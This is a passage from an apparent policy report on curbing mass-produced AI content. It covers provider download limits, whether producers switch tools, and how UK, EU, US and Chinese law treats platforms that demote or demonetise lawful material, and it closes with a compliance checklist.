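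The record companies are protecting their royalties and opening a new business. Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, described the Suno deal as the start of a growing source of income for artists and songwriters (Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026)). Universal is developing a remix service with ElevenLabs. Spotify plans to launch a tool for AI covers and remixes in early 2027, reportedly for $4 to $5 a month (Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026)).

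None of these companies has promised to reduce the volume of AI music. Suno had made exports scarcer the week before, but when it launched its new models on September 9, it announced that songs made on Suno could become eligible for distribution through Believe and TuneCore, which place music on streaming services. Constantin (2026), in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, notes that this gives AI songs a route into the same stores as other releases.

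A commercial motive doesn't make a limit less effective, but it affects how long the limit lasts. Suno could sell extra downloads very cheaply if that became more profitable, and outsiders couldn't tell from its stated purpose how much mass uploading it was willing to accept.

### Feeds and writing tools

Some product decisions increase the supply of AI content. OpenAI released Sora on September 30, 2025, as an invitation-only iPhone app in the United States and Canada (Woodbridge and O'Hare, *Dream Machine*, 2026). People downloaded it a million times in under five days. OpenAI said it had designed the app to maximise creation more than consumption, and that the feed would favour videos likely to inspire people to make their own.

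That rule probably made the app less like an endless stream for passive viewers. It also encouraged every viewer to make videos, which users could download and post elsewhere. Meta's Vibes, a feed of short AI videos that launched the same month, let people post their videos directly to Instagram and Facebook.

An AI-only feed might do little harm if its videos stayed there, because viewers would have chosen to watch them. Once the videos leave, they compete with human work for the attention of people who didn't choose AI videos. Sora and Vibes allowed exports, unlike Udio. A provider that wanted to run such a feed responsibly could start by restricting them.

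OpenAI decided in March 2026 to close Sora, apparently for commercial reasons, since the app was expensive to run and its downloads were falling. The closure may have reduced the supply of AI videos, but OpenAI would presumably have kept Sora open if it had been profitable.

LinkedIn's withdrawal of its "enhance your post" tool is closer to a response to harm. It coincided with the introduction of a button for reporting slop. According to Gupta (2026), in *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule*, the proofreader that replaced the tool is meant to correct grammar without changing the writer's voice. Members who struggle with written English therefore keep some of the help they had. LinkedIn also has a business interest in the change, since people may stop reading a feed full of posts that sound alike.

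The effect of the withdrawal alone is unknown, because LinkedIn made several changes at about the same time. Anyone can still paste a draft into ChatGPT, which takes perhaps a minute longer. That extra minute may deter people who clicked "enhance" only because the button was there, but it won't deter those who post AI text for a living.

### Do producers simply switch?

The main objection to restraint by one provider is that producers will move to a rival or an open model. The effect on total supply depends on the provider's share of production and on how many of its producers give up:

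reduction in supply = provider's share × proportion who stop instead of switching

If a provider that generates 30% of the material adopts a limit and 80% of its producers switch, supply falls by 6%. If providers that together generate 90% adopt the same limit and 40% of their producers move to open models, supply falls by 54%. These proportions are invented, and the real ones probably differ between text, music and video.

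Udio ended downloads in late 2025, but the number of AI tracks reaching Deezer still rose from 50,000 a day that November to 90,000 a day in July 2026, the latter figure from RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026). Producers may have moved to Suno, or Udio may have supplied few of the tracks to begin with. The withdrawal may have slowed the growth a little, since the daily figure grew by about 10,000 a month between September and November 2025 and by about 5,000 a month afterwards, but there are too few monthly figures to be sure.

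Suno's cap should be a better test, though it is too early for results. In October, Deezer still reported nearly 90,000 tracks a day, but its running total of detected tracks stopped in August, so the daily figure may also predate the cap. Producers could also have downloaded thousands of songs before September 3 and still be uploading them. Deezer says it can detect music from Suno, Udio and other generators. If it can also tell them apart, it could publish monthly uploads for each. A fall in Suno tracks matched by a rise in others would be strong evidence of switching.

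Open models weaken limits on text the most. Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less on several general measures, and writing a product description doesn't require a leading model. Epoch AI's measures don't cover songs or video, for which producers may still depend on a few companies. MindStudio expects people who make large volumes of music to find open models attractive now that Suno rations downloads, but it gives no figures on how many have switched.

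Joint action would therefore help most with music and video, as long as a handful of providers are clearly better or easier to use than the open alternatives. It would help very little with short articles. Competition law restricts price agreements between rival companies, but a company that deals with all of them can impose similar terms on each. Record companies are in that position, although they have not used it consistently. Warner has deals with the music generators Suno and Udio, but only Suno still allows downloads.

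Distributors could apply a charge that uploaders can't avoid by switching from Suno to an open model. Since April 2024 Spotify has charged labels and distributors €10 a month for each track on which it detects flagrant artificial streaming. TuneCore passes this fee on to the account holder, and charges it again every month the track reappears in Spotify's report. The fee applies only to fraud, but a distributor could also charge a small deposit for each track above a generous monthly allowance, and refund it once the track had attracted a modest number of genuine plays.

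## Legal limits on restricting lawful content

Companies that demote ordinary slop, stop paying for it or refuse to generate it are usually restricting lawful content. Governments disagree about how far to direct these decisions. Britain planned a duty concerning lawful content but dropped it. The European Union mainly regulates how platforms apply their own rules, while the US Supreme Court treats those rules as a form of speech. China's government tells platforms what to suppress.

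### Britain's abandoned duty

The British government introduced its Online Safety Bill in March 2022. The Bill dealt mostly with illegal content and protecting children, but clauses 12 and 13 also covered lawful content that could harm adults, which became known as "legal but harmful". Ministers would have listed the kinds of content in regulations. The largest services would then have had to assess the risk from each kind and state in their terms whether they removed it, restricted access to it, recommended it less or left it alone. They would also have had to apply those terms consistently. A provisional list from July 2022 included posts promoting self-harm or eating disorders, and demonstrably false health claims.

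The Bill did not require anyone to delete a lawful post. Opponents expected companies to delete many anyway, because the regulator, Ofcom, could fine them up to 10% of worldwide revenue, and removing a doubtful post is safer than defending it. Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible, accepted this argument and dropped the duty in November 2022. The suicide-prevention charity Samaritans objected that such content does not stop being dangerous when someone turns 18, and that filters are no substitute for holding companies to account.

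The Online Safety Act 2023 places two replacement duties on the largest services. They must let adults filter out certain content, such as posts encouraging suicide or stirring up hatred. They must also follow their own terms when they remove posts, restrict access to them or ban users. The second duty does not mention demotion or demonetisation, so it gives little help to a British creator whose videos lose their audience.

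Even the original duty would not have covered most slop. The Bill defined harm as physical or psychological, and the content had to pose a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of adults. Dull articles about houseplants do not meet that test, even in large numbers. Donelan's objection would also apply more strongly to a duty to deal with slop, since people agree far less about what slop is than about what promotes an eating disorder.

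### What the EU requires of a platform that demotes

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) leaves platforms free to restrict lawful content but regulates how they do it. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, "content moderation" explicitly includes demotion and demonetisation. Three of its articles matter most here:

- Article 14: a service must describe its restrictions in its terms, in clear language, including any use of algorithms. It must apply them in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with regard to users' fundamental rights.
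- Article 17: a service that hosts users' content must give the affected user reasons when it removes or demotes an item, restricts payment or suspends an account. The reasons must arrive no later than the restriction. They must include the facts, the rule, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision.
- Article 20: a platform must accept complaints for at least six months, and may not decide them by automated means alone.

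Small companies are exempt from Article 20 but not from Article 17. Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide. The body's decision does not bind the platform, but the platform pays the fees if it loses. *Using terms and conditions to apply fundamental rights to content moderation* concludes that Article 14 could in principle let users invoke fundamental rights against a private platform, though much depends on how courts and regulators apply it.

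Article 17 has an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content". Leerssen (2023), in *An end to shadow banning?*, reads it as a narrow exception for advertising spam. High-volume slop qualifies only if it is also commercial and deceptive. A platform that demotes 10,000 accurate but tedious product articles must therefore explain the demotion to their author. Leerssen thinks the exception may be too rigid, since a brand-new account gets the same rights as an established one. But he prefers this rigidity to secrecy, because outsiders have had no way to check platforms' claims that they need secrecy.

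Demotion is harder to identify because every ranking puts some posts below others. Leerssen suggests looking at the order of operations. One system first scores posts by how relevant or engaging they are likely to be, and a second system may then lower the score of a post that breaks a rule. Under this approach, the second step is demotion, and a platform can report it even if it can't say how many views the post lost. A change to the first step affects everyone and requires no individual notice. For example, Facebook once reduced the weight of "angry" reactions to zero because they were associated with disinformation, and nobody would have received a notice.

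This gives platforms a way around the duty. Instead of penalizing individual channels for repetitive content and explaining each decision, a video site could change its ranking formula so that such channels rank lower, without explaining anything to their owners. It would still have to publish the main parameters of its recommendation system under Article 27, but Leerssen warns that these descriptions may be too general to be useful.

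Snapchat allows people to upload wholly AI-generated videos but has a rule against recommending them. Article 17 requires platforms to give reasons when they restrict content that is illegal or "incompatible with" their terms. Snap could argue that it owes no reasons because these videos break no rule. A creator could answer that the rule about recommendations is itself one of Snap's terms, because the Act's definition covers every clause that governs the relationship between a platform and its users, whatever the clause is called. The creator's reading seems better, since otherwise a platform could avoid the duty by labelling everything it demotes as permitted.

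### Systemic risks and ChatGPT

Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act also require services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, public health, minors or fundamental rights. As Rijsbosch and colleagues explain, the Act suggests measures, including labels on realistic fakes, but does not require any of them. Slop is covered only if it contributes to one of the listed risks. The thousands of fake French news sites designed to be promoted in Google Discover plausibly threaten media pluralism, which the Act protects. Adavia Davis's history documentaries probably don't contribute to any listed risk, even if they draw viewers away from other history channels.

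Enforcement so far has concerned other matters. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports about €870 million in fines under the Act. AliExpress and Temu were fined most of that over illegal goods, and X was fined the other €120 million for failings in moderation and transparency.

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which places it in the top tier of the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT qualified because it can search the web and its search function had about 159 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties.

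Commentators disagree about how much of ChatGPT this covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, says the Act should apply, for example, when someone asks who is standing in a local election, but perhaps not when they discuss whom to vote for. Calling ChatGPT a platform would have created a different problem, because platforms are generally not liable for what their users upload, and OpenAI might have claimed the same protection for text its own model wrote. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the Commission did not separate ChatGPT's functions, and argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess.

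If they are right, OpenAI might have to consider the effects of millions of people using ChatGPT to write articles in bulk, but a risk assessment would not oblige it to refuse such requests. The designation also makes ChatGPT a search engine, not a host, so customers gain no new right to be given reasons when the model declines a request.

### What 153 million explanations show

Platforms must send their statements of reasons to a public database. In *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, Sekwenz (2026) counted 153,138,573 statements filed under the content type "synthetic media" between September 2023 and April 2026. Of these, 98.9% reported only a visibility restriction.

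That percentage is easy to misread, because the Act classes removal as a restriction of visibility. Most of these statements report that a platform took something down:

| Measure reported | Statements | Share of all statements |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | 129.8 million | 84.8% |
| Demotion | 19.1 million | 12.5% |
| Label | 1.42 million | 0.9% |
| Other limits on visibility | 1.16 million | 0.8% |

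The figures show that platforms routinely demote content. Outsiders could not have counted these demotions a few years ago. Platforms acted on their own initiative in 98% of cases, and hardly ever because a user or an official "trusted flagger" complained.

The statements are much less informative about AI content. Sekwenz stresses that the database counts statements, not distinct posts, and that a platform may have removed a synthetic video for an unrelated reason, such as nudity. Facebook, Instagram and Threads, all owned by Meta, supplied about 98% of the statements, so the total mostly reflects how Meta fills in the form. Of the four platforms that Rijsbosch and colleagues examined, only Instagram and X seemed to use the category, so a search for synthetic media reveals almost nothing about YouTube or TikTok.

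The small number of labels is not evidence that platforms rarely label, because a label that doesn't affect a post's audience may not count as a restriction, in which case no statement is required. The category also doesn't distinguish a single deepfake from the five-hundredth episode of a repetitive cartoon. To learn how often platforms act against mass production, researchers would need platforms to use a separate code for it consistently.

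### Marking and disclosure under the AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act applies earlier, when someone generates or publishes the material. It imposes two main duties. AI providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, except when the tool only assists with standard editing or barely alters the original. Deployers (people and companies that use AI professionally) must tell their audience when content is a deepfake or is AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest.

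According to HaystackID, both duties began to apply on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, delayed other parts of the AI Act but did not change that date. It did give systems already on the market until December 2, 2026 to start marking their output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though small companies face the lower of the two.

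The Act's duty to disclose AI-generated text does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. This exemption makes sense for a newspaper whose reporter drafts with AI and whose editor checks the result. But a content farm can also name an editor, who may spend ten seconds on each article. The farm would then also be exempt unless a regulator could show that the review was a sham.

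For pictures and video, the Commission issued guidelines in July 2026. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that a deepfake need only resemble something that exists or plausibly could, and that the creator need not intend to deceive. Things that defy the laws of nature generally fall outside the definition. The table applies these rules to some familiar kinds of slop, supposing that the publisher is in the EU and acts professionally:

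| Material | Must the provider mark it? | Must the publisher tell the audience? |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand houseplant articles | Yes | No, since houseplants are hardly a matter of public interest |
| An AI-written news site | Yes | Yes, unless someone reviews the text and takes responsibility |
| A realistic clip of lions attacking people in Paris | Yes | Yes |
| A man turning into a snake | Yes | Probably not |
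| Five hundred children's cartoons | Yes | No |

Article 50 therefore covers nearly all slop when a model produces it, but requires a visible notice on only a small part of it. The Act also exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, which may include many of those who post AI clips. It does not limit quantity, so a producer who marks and discloses everything may publish any number of videos. The Act helps with this problem mainly indirectly, by giving platforms marks that they can count.

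### Curation as speech in the United States

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (July 2024), the US Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms moderate content. The Texas law barred them from "censoring" users for their viewpoint, and defined the word to include demonetising a post or reducing its visibility. Florida's law limited platforms' ability to demote posts by or about political candidates, and required platforms to explain their decisions to users.

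The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered, such as direct messages and online marketplaces. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, also gave guidance on feeds. She reasoned that Facebook, like a newspaper choosing and arranging other people's articles, expresses something when it applies its own standards to decide what appears in its News Feed and in what order. The government may not override those choices to produce a mix of opinions it considers better balanced.

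On this view, a platform that demotes slop under a published standard is exercising a constitutional right. A law ordering platforms to demote slop would conflict with the same principle, so courts would probably strike down an American version of the British duty.

The limits of this protection are uncertain. Five of the nine justices joined the passages on feeds, and Justice Samuel Alito called them non-binding. Kagan expressly did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards of the platform's own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked whether a platform still expresses a view if it leaves the decision to an AI tool. A slop classifier could raise that question. A company that trains its classifier on human ratings, as YouTube did for borderline videos, would have a stronger case that it is expressing a view than one that simply asks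 a model to hide whatever looks bad. The case did not concern AI providers, and it is unclear how courts would treat a model's refusal to write something.

Regulators have pressed platforms anyway. In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, invited the public to report platforms that had demonetised or "shadow banned" them because of their opinions or affiliations. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said such conduct might be illegal. That August, Ferguson warned Google that Gmail's spam filter might break the law if it blocked Republican fundraising emails more often than Democratic ones. Google replied that the filter relies on neutral signals, such as how many messages a sender sends and how often people mark them as spam.

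The Gmail dispute is the closest to slop, because it concerned bulk messages. A rule based on volume can affect one party more if that party's campaigns send more email, and those campaigns will then see the rule as biased. Neither the inquiry nor the letter imposed a penalty, but both give a company a reason to demote less, as Meta chose to do in January 2025, or to demote without saying so. American creators would often not find out, because the US has no regulation of hidden demotion comparable to the European and Chinese rules, according to *Great Disappearance Acts* (Friedmann, 2026).

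California does regulate provenance. HaystackID reports that, since August 2, 2026, state law has required providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio. The law does not cover text. Large platforms take on related duties on January 1, 2027.

### China's state-led model

China has gone furthest in telling platforms how to handle lawful but unwanted content. Its rules on the online "information ecosystem", in force since March 2020, distinguish illegal information from undesirable information, such as articles whose exaggerated headlines do not match their contents. Platforms must resist spreading undesirable information and keep it out of prominent places such as home pages and trending lists.

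Labelling rules followed on September 1, 2025. Providers must add visible labels to several kinds of AI-generated content and hidden labels to the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label. They must tell viewers that an item is AI-generated if they find the label, possibly AI-generated if only the uploader says so, and suspected to be AI-generated if they detect other traces of AI generation. These three grades show uncertainty more clearly than a single label would. The rules bind every platform, whereas the EU's DSA only suggests labelling to the largest ones.

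China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, enforces its priorities through campaigns. In April 2025, it began a two-phase campaign against the misuse of AI. The plan for the second phase named content farms that use AI to mass-produce low-quality, near-identical text to attract traffic. Few governments have identified such content so directly as a target.

In June 2025 the regulator announced that the first phase had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 items and penalized more than 3,700 accounts. These numbers provide little information about slop, because the first phase concentrated on AI tools, including unregistered services and ones that undress people in photographs, and the regulator did not report low-quality content separately. It also did not report a total to compare the removals with, the number of mistakes or what people saw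 afterwards. The regulator was reporting on its own campaign, and companies that want to please it have a reason to err on the side of removal.

The second phase put content farms on the same list as rumours, impersonation and vulgar material. A government that decides what counts as a rumour can use such a campaign against critics as easily as against spammers, and AI satire of officials would obviously be suppressed. China's approach can probably remove bulk content quickly, but with harm to lawful speech that its published figures do not record. Friedmann compares China's rules on recommendation algorithms with the EU's AI Act and concludes that neither ensures enough transparency or redress for people whose posts lose visibility.

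### Before restricting lawful material

A company about to demote, demonetise or refuse something lawful could work through these steps:

1. Establish which laws apply. The answer depends on where the users are, how many there are, and whether the service hosts other people's content or generates its own.
2. Put the restriction in the published terms first, describing the conduct (for example, "many near-identical uploads") and any automated tools.
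3. Decide whether the measure penalizes particular items or accounts, or changes the ranking for everyone. In the EU, users affected by a penalty are owed reasons. If the company prefers a general change because it avoids giving notice, it should expect a regulator to ask about that.
4. Assume that the EU's spam exception does not apply unless the content is commercial, high in volume and deceptive.
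5. Send the reasons by the time the restriction starts, and have a qualified person supervise the complaints.
6. In the United States, keep a record of the company's own editorial reasons. Before launch, check whether the rule affects one political side more, and be ready to explain why if it does.
7. For a refusal by an AI provider, point to the clause in the usage policy, or say plainly that the model declined although no clause forbids the request. Closing an account needs more care than declining one request, because some features of a chatbot may count as hosting under EU law.
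8. Record errors and reversals from the first day. Article 15 of the DSA requires all but small companies to publish how many complaints they received, how many decisions they reversed, and how accurate their automated tools are.
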